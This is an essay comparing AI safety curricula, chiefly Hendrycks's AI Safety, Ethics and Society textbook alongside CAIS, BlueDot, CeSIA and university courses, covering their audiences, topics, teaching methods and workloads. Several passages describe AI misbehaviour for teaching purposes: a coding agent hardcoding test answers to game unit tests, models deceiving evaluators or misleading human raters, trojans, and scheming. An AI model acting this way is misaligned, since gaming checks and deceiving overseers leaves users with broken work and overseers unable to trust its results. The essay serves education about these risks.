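# Hendrycks's AI Safety, Ethics and Society compared with other AI safety curricula

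## The courses, their makers and their intended students

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. It includes technical work on the systems as well as ethics, law and international politics. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (AISES) is a textbook on the subject by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. CAIS put the book online in 2024 and runs a free course of the same name. Other curricula cover some of the same topics. CAIS has an older course for people who already know machine learning, and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that grew out of a Cambridge group, teaches several courses online. The French centre CeSIA publishes a free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. Some universities also offer courses, and students run reading groups for one another.

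### How the courses came about

For years, newcomers to AI safety had no course to take. Researchers put their ideas in papers and forum posts, and as late as 2020 the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, or to talk to someone who already worked in the field. Beginners couldn't easily tell a seminal post from a half-baked one, so they lost a lot of time and each built their own understanding of the field from scratch. Talking to researchers took up the researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask a stranger basic questions.

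A discussion group in Cambridge, England, that met to read AI safety papers had the same trouble. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the same few ideas. In November 2020 the organisers discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. In the first run, from January to March 2021, ten leaders of local AI safety groups worked through the readings in two groups of five, partly so that they could lead later rounds. That summer the Cambridge organisers, who belonged to the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), opened a second round to applicants from anywhere.

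They called it AGI Safety Fundamentals, AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most intellectual work. It was a cohort course, in which participants met on fixed dates in small groups, each with a facilitator to lead the discussion. From 2022 the same team ran it as BlueDot Impact, and the course was later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes a student reading group at MIT that uses the same name but has its own syllabus.

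CAIS released its first course, Intro to ML Safety (ML is machine learning), in 2022, after Hendrycks had spent eight months on it. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* called Ngo's curriculum the best resource for anyone who wanted "a conceptual overview of AI safety", but listed three shortcomings in what was available. No course introduced students to empirical research, in which people run experiments on machine learning models, and none had the lectures, readings and assignments of an ordinary university course, which made universities less likely to teach one. Most of the existing material also assumed that readers were more open than average to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. CAIS thought this last shortcoming was perhaps the most important, because it wanted to bring in machine learning researchers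 who might not share that openness.

CAIS offered no data for the claim about readers' openness, but the Cambridge organisers' experience is consistent with it. They advertised the summer 2021 round on AI safety and effective altruism mailing lists, among other places, and most participants had read a book or a few posts on AI safety before applying. A curriculum can serve such people well and still put off a machine learning researcher who has given AI safety little thought.

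Intro to ML Safety also defined terms that Hendrycks later reused in the textbook and that others in the field use differently. Robustness means that a model behaves acceptably under attack or in unusual conditions. Monitoring means detecting hazards in an AI system before they grow, including by inspecting its inner workings. CAIS acknowledged that alignment "has varying definitions" and defined it as reducing the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. On that definition, alignment is one of several parts of safety, and a course with "alignment" in its title may cover more or less than CAIS's section of that name. Systemic safety, the least familiar of these terms, means reducing AI risk by improving the surroundings in which people build and use AI, for instance by strengthening cyberdefence or helping institutions make better decisions.

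Nearly every curriculum mentions proxy gaming, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, which happens when a system scores well on a stand-in measure but misses the goal behind it. CAIS put methods for detecting it under monitoring, although one could just as well call proxy gaming a failure of alignment.

CAIS tried out the new course that summer with the students of ML Safety Scholars, a paid programme that taught machine learning first and then Intro to ML Safety. CAIS hoped that university faculty would eventually teach the course too.

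When AISES appeared in 2024, beginners already had at least two structured introductions to the field, so a third needed a different justification. CAIS gave one in its launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which draws partly on the book's preface. It argued that understanding the risks from AI requires knowledge from several academic disciplines "which have so far not been combined in a single text". These include economics, international relations and safety engineering, which covers the methods that fields such as aviation and nuclear power use to analyse and prevent accidents. CAIS also argued that such general frameworks would remain useful as AI systems change. For example, a reader who has learned some game theory can apply it to companies, states or AI systems.

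CAIS claimed only that no single book brought subjects such as game theory and accident prevention together to help readers understand AI risk. It didn't deny that good textbooks on each subject had existed long before 2024. The old complaint about scattered writing also persisted. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists "consolidating fragmented knowledge on AI risk" among the book's main goals, along with making the core ideas more precise and lowering the barriers to entry.

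Universities also teach AI safety. CeSIA lists two completed runs of a master's-level course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's elite *grandes écoles*, with the AI Safety Atlas as the teaching material. In the autumn of 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) describes the course as covering both the technical side and the effects on society. That same term, the University of California, San Diego offered *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), which opened with a refresher on deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's AI systems.

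Some of these teachers have ties to the companies whose products they discuss. Barak is on both the Harvard faculty and OpenAI's technical staff. He disclosed this on the course page as a potential conflict of interest, adding that it would be a great success if graduates went to work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. Hendrycks has advised the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. CAIS mentioned both roles when it advertised an AISES cohort to political scientists in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025).

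### Who each course is for

The makers disagree more about what students should already know than about why AI safety matters. The table lists each curriculum's intended students and expected background. The Harvard row describes the autumn 2025 edition.

| Curriculum | Intended students | Expected background |
|---|---|---|
| AISES (CAIS) | Students, professionals and general readers from any discipline | None |
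| Intro to ML Safety (CAIS) | People with a machine learning background who want to do empirical safety research | Deep learning; linear algebra or introductory statistics; multivariate differential calculus |
| AGI Strategy (BlueDot) | Professionals from any field; students and early-career people who want to see the whole field before choosing a direction | None |
| Technical AI Safety (BlueDot) | Researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers | The basics of how language models learn |
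| Frontier AI Governance (BlueDot) | People interested in policy, to judge by its title | Not established |
| AI Safety Atlas (CeSIA) | Reading groups, bootcamps and university classes | None stated |
| CS 2881R (Harvard) | Graduate-level students | Mathematical maturity, including proofs, probability and information theory; undergraduate machine learning; Python |

"None" in the AISES row is accurate but could mislead. Hendrycks writes that readers need not have studied AI or philosophy, that they can choose which chapters to read, and that they can follow the main points without the few mathematical formulas. Taylor & Francis, which publishes the print edition, recommends *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* first to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates, then to anyone else who wants an overview of the subject. The book assumes no prior knowledge, but its three parts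 come to nearly 500 pages and will be easier for people used to academic reading.

Intro to ML Safety, by contrast, has a reputation for being harder to enter than it is. *Self study*, an online directory of courses, calls it a "PhD-level survey course", but CAIS asked for much less. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, its call for applicants to a round in early 2023, gave a college course as an example of enough deep learning, and AP Statistics, an American secondary school class, as an example of enough statistics. Anyone without some deep learning, though, would struggle with the coding assignments. The 2022 announcement named undergraduates among the intended students. CAIS also told applicants that the course overlapped little with AGI Safety Fundamentals, so people could benefit whether or not they had taken that course.

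BlueDot Impact uses the word "technical" more loosely. Students on its *Technical AI Safety* course need to know roughly how developers train language models, that data, algorithms and computing power drive progress, and that gradient descent adjusts a neural network step by step towards a better score. BlueDot says that its two-hour primer, AI Foundations, is enough preparation. A software engineer who has never trained a model could therefore join after reading the primer, but would have to study deep learning before taking CAIS's technical course. Harvard's course had the strictest requirement, as Barak expected students to be able to train a basic neural network before the first lecture.

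BlueDot strongly recommends AGI Strategy as preparation for Technical AI Safety but doesn't require it. AI Safety Montréal, a local group that teaches BlueDot's curriculum in person, gives the clearest account of the course's audience. Its *AGI Strategy course* is open to professionals in any field who wonder whether their experience could be useful, and to people who have watched the debate from a distance and want a structured introduction. Of the BlueDot courses in the table, AGI Strategy is the closest match to AISES. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* follows Technical AI Safety and is for people who can already code and want to publish a small piece of work. Graduates of Technical AI Safety get priority for places.

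BlueDot and CAIS have dealt with mixed audiences differently. BlueDot sorts people into separate courses, because one of its founders concluded that the old Cambridge reading group had tried to serve beginners and experts together and suited neither. The separation was still incomplete in early 2023, when the alignment course was meant mainly for software engineers and students of technical subjects but the organisers expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds. Hendrycks wrote one modular book for everybody. This is simpler for readers who don't yet know which kind of student they are, but it leaves more of the choosing to them.

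The two organisations also emphasise different outcomes for their students. BlueDot describes itself as building a workforce and says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". In its launch announcement, CAIS also mentioned people who might contribute through research or other careers, but it put understanding first. In a later advertisement to political scientists, it asked them to apply the expertise they already had. By that standard, a diplomat who finishes AISES and stays a diplomat is a success. BlueDot would probably not call that a failure, but its course pages give far more space to jobs and fellowships in the field.

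### What is on offer in late 2026

On the AISES website, Hendrycks now directs readers first to a different course, *Introduction to AI Safety*, which is free on the teaching platform Coursera. He describes it as "an abridged and updated version" of the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governance. CAIS announced the course in its newsletter on 13 October 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The book dates from 2024, so its account of what AI can do was due for an update. The course is also much shorter than the book, which has eight chapters, and subjects such as safety engineering and machine ethics have no module of their own. People who want the whole argument still need the book, which is free to read online and also available in print from Taylor & Francis and as an audiobook on Spotify.

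It is unclear whether CAIS still runs the facilitated AISES course. The first cohort was scheduled for July to October 2024. The book's website shows projects from two more, in spring and summer 2025, and Edson advertised another for 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. No announcement of a later cohort has been found. The website has carried a link inviting people to join the course, but the link may be out of date. The issue headlines of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter* from June to November 2026 mention the new introductory course and no new cohort, but this is weak evidence because a call for applications wouldn't normally make the headline. CAIS may have replaced the cohorts with the Coursera course or only paused them. Anyone who wants a facilitator and a group may want to ask CAIS whether another cohort is planned.

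The lectures, readings and assignments for Intro to ML Safety are public, so anyone can work through them alone. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a facilitated round from February to April 2023 and advertised a later one, from 12 June to 14 August, in *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*. *CAIS Field Building*, the center's page for newcomers and researchers, lists both the online course and the facilitated programme as student resources but gives no dates for a next round.

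BlueDot is the safer choice for a free live group. It runs many Technical AI Safety groups across time zones and matches applicants to one by their availability, so nobody has to wait for a yearly intake. The Montréal version of AGI Strategy is now running on Monday evenings, from 23 November to 21 December 2026. Its materials are in English, and its sessions are in English or French depending on demand.

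The AI Safety Atlas is open source, and CeSIA encourages people to start courses with it. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* offers organisers facilitation guides, help with adapting the curriculum and certificates that carry CeSIA's name beside their own. It lists two programmes as active: AI Safety Collab, an international scheme in which local groups teach the material, and the Hungarian group that takes part in it. University courses are the hardest for outsiders to get into, though Barak planned to record the Harvard lectures and post them online where the guest speakers agreed.

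## What each curriculum covers and how it orders the field

All these curricula explain how developers train AI models and how the models can go wrong, but they emphasise different subjects. Hendrycks treats a misbehaving model as one of several causes of catastrophe and spends most of his book on the others. The discussion courses derived from AGI Safety Fundamentals focus on the model's goals. Several university teachers build their courses around mathematics or current research.

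### The textbook's eight chapters

Chapter 1 adapts *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper in which Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorted the dangers into four categories. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. In an AI race, companies or armed forces neglect safety because they fear falling behind. Organisational risks are accidents at the firms that build and run the systems, and rogue AIs are systems that humans can no longer control.

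Hendrycks pairs each category of risk with a later chapter. Malicious use goes with chapter 8, on governance. AI races go with chapter 7, on collective action problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Organisational risks go with chapter 4, on safety engineering, and rogue AIs with chapter 3, on making a single AI system safe. He admits the match is imperfect, since many of the ideas apply to more than one category. The pairing still explains why the book has only one chapter on making a single AI system safe, though many readers would expect that subject to fill it.

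The remaining chapters supply background. Chapter 2 explains machine learning without mathematics, including scaling laws, which describe the regular way models improve as developers add data and computing power. Chapter 5 covers complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts. Hendrycks applies the idea to neural networks and to the societies that use them. Chapter 6 discusses what goals people should give an AI system once they can control it. It covers law, fairness, theories of wellbeing, and social welfare functions, which combine each person's wellbeing into one score for a whole society.

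*AI Safety, Ethics and Society* gives more than 200 pages to its part on ethics and society and about 160 to its part on safety. Chapters 6 and 7 are the longest, at about 80 pages each. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating, takes up 23 pages, while the section on alignment takes up 19. The length of that section slightly understates the book's coverage of alignment, because Hendrycks also discusses rogue AIs in chapter 1 and, in the section on monitoring, the unexpected emergence of goals.

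Hendrycks deliberately gives little space to misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage. He writes that other authors have covered them well and that he wanted to concentrate on new, large-scale risks. He makes an exception for bias, which chapter 6 covers in a section on fairness.

### What came from Intro to ML Safety

Much of the textbook grew out of CAIS's 2022 technical course. The table matches the parts of that course with the chapters that now cover them.

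| Part of Intro to ML Safety | Place in the textbook |
|---|---|
| Background: review of deep learning | Chapter 2 |
| Hazard analysis: risk decomposition, accident models, black swans | Chapter 4 |
| Robustness | Chapter 3 |
| Monitoring | Chapter 3, though proxy gaming and trojans now fall under robustness |
| Alignment: honesty, power-seeking, machine ethics | Chapter 3; machine ethics in chapter 6 |
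| Systemic safety: better decisions, cyberdefence, cooperative AI | Chapter 3, briefly; cooperation in chapter 7 |
| Existential risk | Chapter 1; the balance between safety and capabilities in chapter 3 |

Some of the textbook's apparently new material therefore has earlier origins. The 2022 lecture on machine ethics mentioned an automated moral parliament, in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain over a decision, and chapter 6 of the textbook has a section on building one into AI systems. The hazard analysis lectures took their approach from the earlier *Complex Systems for AI Safety*. CAIS had also planned a lecture on how humans and AI might evolve together, which probably became the textbook's section on evolutionary pressures.

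The textbook adds governance, economics, law and theories of wellbeing. The older course left these out because CAIS had decided to exclude any research area without an experimental machine learning side, as *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explained. The textbook is for readers from every discipline, so there was no reason to keep that rule.

Hendrycks dropped the 2022 course's five programming assignments. In one, students implemented methods for making models robust to attack. In another, they looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that only a particular input sets off. They also used tools for inspecting a model's inner workings to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics. Hendrycks cut most of the mathematics too, but put some of the more formal material, on topics such as utility functions, reinforcement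 learning and evolutionary game theory, in appendices on the book's website.

### Two tools from safety engineering

Chapter 4 has fewer counterparts in other curricula than any other part of the textbook. Two of its tools are simple enough to try on an example.

Suppose developers train an AI agent to write software by rewarding it for passing unit tests, which are automatic checks on pieces of code. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives passing such tests as a typical proxy for what people want, which is working code. The agent can pass by writing the expected answers straight into the program, which is an example of proxy gaming. The program will then fail when a user enters something the tests didn't include.

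Risk decomposition splits the danger into factors that different people can work on. The version in Intro to ML Safety was:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of harm, including its probability and severity. Exposure is how far people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them when they do. Suppose the agent cheats on 2% of tasks, a quarter of the bad programs get past the company's reviewers, and one in ten of those causes a failure costing £50,000. (These figures are invented.) The expected loss per task is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 × £50,000, or £25. Halving any factor reduces it to £12.50. The company can use the equation to compare paying for better training, more careful review or a backup system.

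The 2022 course tied each factor to a field of research: alignment reduces hazards, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry found these pairings hard to follow, because exposure to a hazard means standing in its way, whereas monitoring reveals a hidden hazard. Woodside, who helped create the course, answered a related complaint by pointing out that a monitor could recognise a situation too dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using it there. That would reduce exposure in the ordinary sense, but plenty of monitoring doesn't work that way.

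The engineer would have preferred the simpler formula of probability times severity, since preventive measures lower the probability and emergency measures lower the severity. The textbook has sections on both a "classic" and a "disaster" risk equation.

The other tool, nines of reliability, is a way of counting how dependable something is. If a system works with probability p, its number of nines is:

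k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

At 99.9% reliability the chance of failure is 0.001, so k is 3. At 99% it is 2, and at 95% about 1.3. These differences matter more than the percentages suggest. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would fail 100 times at 99% reliability and 10 times at 99.9%. Reliability also falls quickly over long tasks. If a job has 100 independent steps, each with three nines, and any failed step ruins it, the job succeeds about 90% of the time, which is one nine.

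The formula requires p, which proxy gaming makes hard to know. If the company measures reliability with the same unit tests, the cheating agent passes them all and looks better than an honest one. It is also hard to know p when a model can tell that it is being evaluated, or when a disaster has no precedent and so nobody has a failure rate for it. Hendrycks supplements the nines with a section in chapter 3 on models that deceive their evaluators and 18 pages in chapter 4 on rare, extreme events.

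### Courses that start elsewhere

The reading group at MIT begins with machine learning and trends in AI progress, then divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what developers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained model has adopted that objective. The engineer's review describes a failure of each kind. In the outer alignment failure, an AI system playing a boat-racing game piled up points by exploiting a bug and never raced properly, because the score was a poor measure of good racing. In the inner alignment failure, researchers rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Cheese was the right thing to reward, but the mouse had learned a different goal that worked just as well in training.

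Hendrycks doesn't organise the textbook around this distinction, and his section on alignment deals mainly with deception and the pursuit of power. In MIT AI Alignment's summer 2026 programme, the alignment units are followed by threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause harm, and then by technical remedies. These include AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it has harmful goals, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The programme's one governance unit covers civil liability law, control of computing power and American export controls on China. The textbook's governance chapter is nearly 50 pages long and also discusses how companies are structured and who should have access to powerful AI.

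BlueDot's early 2023 alignment course followed a similar path. A participant's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) lists a week on misspecified rewards and a week on models that learn the wrong goal, followed by two on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose work people can't easily check. The course then covered interpretability, followed by a week on governance that participants could swap for one on agent foundations, the theory of what goals and agency are. BlueDot has since moved strategy and governance into separate courses.

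Barak organized his 2025 Harvard course by topic, starting with how developers train language models. It then covered security, the written rules that companies give their models, and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Later lectures covered scheming, the economy, interpretability, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military use. In autumn 2026, alignment came up in the sixth lecture, after lectures on cyberattacks, model training, forecasts and economics.

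Two mathematical courses this autumn organize the field in other ways. *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, begins with social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It then covers prediction, AI debate (in which two systems argue and a weaker judge decides) and competition between AI providers. Yevgeny Liokumovich teaches the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) at the University of Toronto. The course starts with scaling laws and the theory of deep learning, then covers the geometry of what happens inside neural networks, games between AI agents, and formal safety guarantees.

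The textbook and both mathematical courses cover game theory, but for different reasons. Hendrycks uses it largely to explain why companies and states race each other. The Toronto course treats AI agents as the players, and Roth uses game theory partly to ask whether competition between AI providers could leave users better off.

### What students learn to do about proxy gaming

These differences have practical effects. Students from different courses would respond to the cheating software agent in different ways.

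A student of Intro to ML Safety would try to detect the cheating. The lecture on emergent behaviour introduced the idea of comparing the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, with a policy that people trust, and treating a large distance between the two as a warning sign. The engineer found this odd, because a model that games a proxy is only doing what its programmers told it to, so the detector would be measuring how badly they had stated the goal. Woodside replied that people often have one good measure that takes a lot of work to apply and another that takes little. A company can't ask an expert to read every program, but it can run tests on all of them. If a detector could predict where the expert's judgment would differ from the test results, the expert would know which programs to read.

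The textbook covers proxy gaming in chapter 1, as the first of the ways an AI could go rogue, and again in chapter 3 under robustness, just before adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). The similarity between the two topics explains the move from monitoring to robustness. An agent that hunts for weaknesses in its tests behaves much like an attacker, and CAIS had argued in 2022 that robustness research could help build reward models (models that score another model's answers during training) that don't "collapse under optimization pressure". On this view, the company should first strengthen the tests, perhaps by hiding some of them from the agent.

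MIT's course covers the problem under outer alignment, and students mostly learn to diagnose it. Under the session plan, *Week 2*, they explain how a proxy differs from the intended goal and judge how far human feedback closes the gap. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. The readings include a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues on how such training can teach models to mislead the raters, so students see that replacing the unit tests with human judges wouldn't end the cheating.

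*AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification*, which appears to be an early version of an AI Safety Atlas chapter, also treats the problem as outer alignment. It explains rewards first and then Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. It then presents reward hacking as an example of a general problem with optimising any imperfect measure.

Harvard students looked for reward hacking in models. In 2025 Barak covered it in the same lecture as scheming and deception, and planned an experiment to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. This October John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a lecture there called "Grading, Reward Hacking, and Alignment", which tied the topic more closely to how developers score a model's work.

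Roth's course has no unit on proxy gaming, but an early topic shows why some proxies are bound to be wrong. Suppose three people rank three answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number, and no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Any such score will therefore misstate the majority's preference in at least one comparison, and neither more data nor better tests can fix that. The course then covers methods that work with the comparisons directly, such as treating the choice of answer as a game between two models.

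### The dispute over breadth

Hendrycks combines so many disciplines because AI risk has many causes, including the decisions of developers, policymakers and armed forces. He also thinks most people already reason about AI risk with models they have never spelled out, and he would rather they used explicit ones that other fields have tested.

Barak had similar ambitions for the Harvard course. In *Call for suggestions* he said he wanted to cover everything from malfunction and bias to arms races and loss of control, draw lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, and discuss policy. He called these wishes "somewhat conflicting", and 13 lectures of under three hours each left little time for depth. Interpretability got a single session shared by four guest speakers. Barak recovered some depth by having a group of students run a small experiment for each lecture. Partway through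 the term, he reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that this was working well.

The engineer's review contains the most detailed case against breadth, although it covers Intro to ML Safety, not the textbook. The engineer liked the accident models, having used such methods at work, but couldn't see what cyberdefence, forecasting or cooperative AI had to do with getting AI to pursue human values. One method for analysing accidents in complex systems came up early in the course and never again. The engineer also complained that the lectures on existential risk quoted famous people instead of explaining concretely how today's systems could lead to disaster.

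On cyberdefence, Woodside replied that a careful developer's models are no safer than its security, because a thief could use them recklessly. A reader of the review defended the thin treatment of existential risk, arguing that some students came only for the technical content and might leave if the course seemed to require them to accept the larger argument. The engineer replied that it would then be better to cut the chapter. Woodside also noted that the section was unfinished at the time.

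The textbook deals with part of this criticism, since chapter 1 describes how catastrophes could happen and chapters 4 and 5 make much more use of the systems view of accidents. The question of relevance is harder to answer, because the book devotes 84 pages to collective action problems. Some of the borrowed tools are clearly useful. The software company can use risk decomposition to see that review and backups would limit the damage from proxy gaming, even if nobody knows how to train the agent not to cheat. But somebody still has to work on the training, and a student who wants to do that needs to know in detail how reward models, oversight and interpretability work. Nineteen pages on alignment can't teach that, and neither can a reading group that spends a single week on each topic.

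In an endorsement at the front of the textbook, Barak recommends it even to people who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments, "if only for the unique coverage of both the technical and social aspects". Publishers choose such endorsements, but Barak at least gives breadth as his reason. Liokumovich uses both approaches in his course at Toronto. He expects his students to attempt original mathematical research, and the course's Fields Institute page lists Hendrycks's textbook as suggested reading, along with lecture notes from more technical courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard.

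## How each course is taught and kept current

Anyone can study the AISES textbook or the Intro to ML Safety materials alone. People who join a course also get a fixed schedule and other students to debate the material with, and in some courses a teacher checks their work.

### Getting in

CAIS and BlueDot Impact offer their courses for free but ask people to apply. BlueDot tells *AGI Strategy* applicants "We don't care about your CV" and looks instead for people who intend to act on what they learn.

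ML Safety Scholars was harder to get into. Woodside, who managed the programme, reported that CAIS admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants. The odds were similar at Harvard, where 274 people filled in an interest form for a class of about 70. Barak had applicants complete what he called "homework zero" in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). They had to replicate a version of a published experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing starts behaving badly in general. He offered each applicant up to $40 for computing costs.

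Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the staff weighed the homework together with each applicant's interest and background. The staff could tell from the homework whether an applicant could get someone else's experiment to run, which they couldn't have learned from an essay. This kind of screening makes sense for a research seminar, but it would have kept most of the intended students out of AISES, which is for people from any discipline.

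### A week's work

For nine weeks, AISES participants read the textbook, watched lecture videos and met in small groups with a facilitator. Everyone in a group had read the same author, so discussions could start from shared definitions.

BlueDot Impact uses short pieces by many authors. In each unit of its AGI Strategy course, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. Some readings are optional, and participants can choose between others. The technical course, for example, offers four one-hour options on how AI companies test for safety, one each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

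The exercises in the governance course resemble a policy adviser's work. According to AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, which follows BlueDot's curriculum, participants write a short briefing for a decision-maker, map who can act on advanced AI, make the best case for a view they disagree with, and test whether a policy proposal would hold up if AI advanced very fast.

Discussion takes up 40% of the hours in AGI Strategy but about a fifth in Intro to ML Safety. CAIS's call for applicants to that course's early 2023 round described a weekly workload of about one hour of recorded lectures, one to two hours of reading, one to two hours of written assignments and one hour of discussion. CAIS paid $500 to each person who finished. According to the course's *Schedule*, only people who joined the programme could have their work graded and take part in the discussions.

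ML Safety Scholars gave students far more support. Its teaching assistants held a combined 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones, and answered written questions between sessions. Students summarised research papers and had to name a real strength and weakness of each. They usually needed 70% to pass an assignment and could resubmit if they failed. CAIS first required students to pass every assignment but later let them skip two.

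The discussions went less well. CAIS had too few assistants to give each small group its own facilitator, so the assistants moved between breakout rooms. Some students had nobody to talk to because the others in their room had turned their cameras off. Woodside decided to hold discussions in future only if each had a facilitator. This is one programme's experience, but it supports BlueDot's and CAIS's decision to put a facilitator in every group. One such course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* (the older version of BlueDot's governance course), cost about £600 per participant to run.

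Woodside also regretted making each week's assignments due at the start of the week after next, because students put off even the lectures by a week. He recommended frequent deadlines, each set for when students should have finished the work.

At Harvard, students read papers in advance, discussed them online and then came to a class of nearly three hours, usually with a guest lecturer. In most weeks a group of about four students also presented an experiment. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the opening week, linked to an experiment on how emergent misalignment generalises. The presentations earned no credit. Rinberg thought they should have, and he would also have enforced the reading a little more.

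Other universities give discussion more weight or assign more homework. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, debates about papers count for 35% of the grade. UC San Diego set eight homeworks, a project and a final quiz. The MIT AI Alignment reading group has the lightest load, with no work outside the weekly meetings.

### What students produce

AISES participants spent the last four weeks of the course, about 20 hours, on a project of their own. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* includes a method for detecting attacks on groups of AI agents, a forecast of how far China might centralise its computing power, and an essay on whether AI systems reason. Participants could therefore practise applying the textbook to their existing profession. But 20 hours is very little time for an experiment unless the participant already knows how to run one.

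BlueDot's older governance course also ended with a four-week project. At the end of the current Technical AI Safety course, participants have an hour to write a one-page plan. Anyone who wants to build something can then apply for the Project Sprint, where BlueDot Impact offers weekly check-ins with an expert and expects a published write-up after 25 hours of work. Past participants have reproduced published findings and fixed research software. Keeping the project separate makes the main course short enough for people with jobs, but they can finish it without having tried research.

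Intro to ML Safety gives students practice implementing methods. It includes programming assignments because, according to Woodside, people can believe they understand an idea and still be unable to make it work in code. The assignments have known answers, though, so students don't learn to choose a question or decide what would count as evidence.

Students in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) recreated a result from one of five papers for the midterm and made a small change, such as using another model or dataset. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four. Each group discussed a one-page proposal with a teaching assistant, wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Barak offered about $500 per project for computing, and most groups used much less. One project investigated subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden trait, such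 as a liking for owls, from seemingly unrelated data like lists of numbers.

Replication also made marking easier, because the staff could compare a student's figure with the one in the paper. The twist was meant to stop students from just running a coding agent on the original code. Rinberg thought that AI tools might eventually make even the twist too easy. Coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so a plain replication already shows less about a student than it did then.

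Written homework has the same problem. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and a chatbot could now give students passable answers to most written questions. Students would find it harder to rely on a chatbot when defending an argument in front of eight people.

### How long the courses take

The table multiplies the weekly hours that organisers published by the number of weeks or units.

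| Course | Published workload | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISES | 13 weeks of about 5 hours | 65 |
| Intro to ML Safety, early 2023 | 8 weeks of at least 5 hours | 40 or more |
| ML Safety Scholars | 9 weeks of 30–40 hours | 270–360 |
| BlueDot's older governance course | 12 weeks of about 5 hours | 60 |
| AGI Strategy | 5 units of 5 hours | 25 |
| Technical AI Safety | 6 units of 5 hours | 30 |
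| Frontier AI Governance | 6 units of 6–7 hours | About 40 |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | Individual project | 25 |
| CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | 13 classes of 2¾ hours | 36 in class, plus reading and projects |

These figures are the organisers' estimates, and actual hours varied. In a survey of ML Safety Scholars graduates, 47% reported working more than 30 hours a week and 78% more than 20, so about a fifth did much less than CAIS had asked for. The $4,500 stipend ($500 a week) let students who would otherwise have needed a summer job put in these hours. AISES also varied in length. The summer 2025 cohort that Edson advertised lasted 12 weeks, or about 60 hours.

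BlueDot's current courses are shorter than its old ones, but the listed length of Frontier AI Governance has risen from 25 hours in an earlier BlueDot Impact summary to 40 in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. Someone who takes AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the Project Sprint in turn will spend about 80 hours, more than AISES took. Participants can compress each of the three discussion courses into five or six days.

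### A book or a reading list

As the sole author of his book, Hendrycks can define a term once and use it throughout. When he discusses governance in chapter 8, he can assume that readers have met risk decomposition and the prisoner's dilemma. BlueDot Impact assigns readings by different authors, so it can't rely on them to build on shared definitions. In Unit 1 of its technical course, one reading is about "specification gaming" and another about "reward hacking", and a beginner has to work out that both terms mean proxy gaming. The optional readings include "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?", whose titles suggest some overlap.

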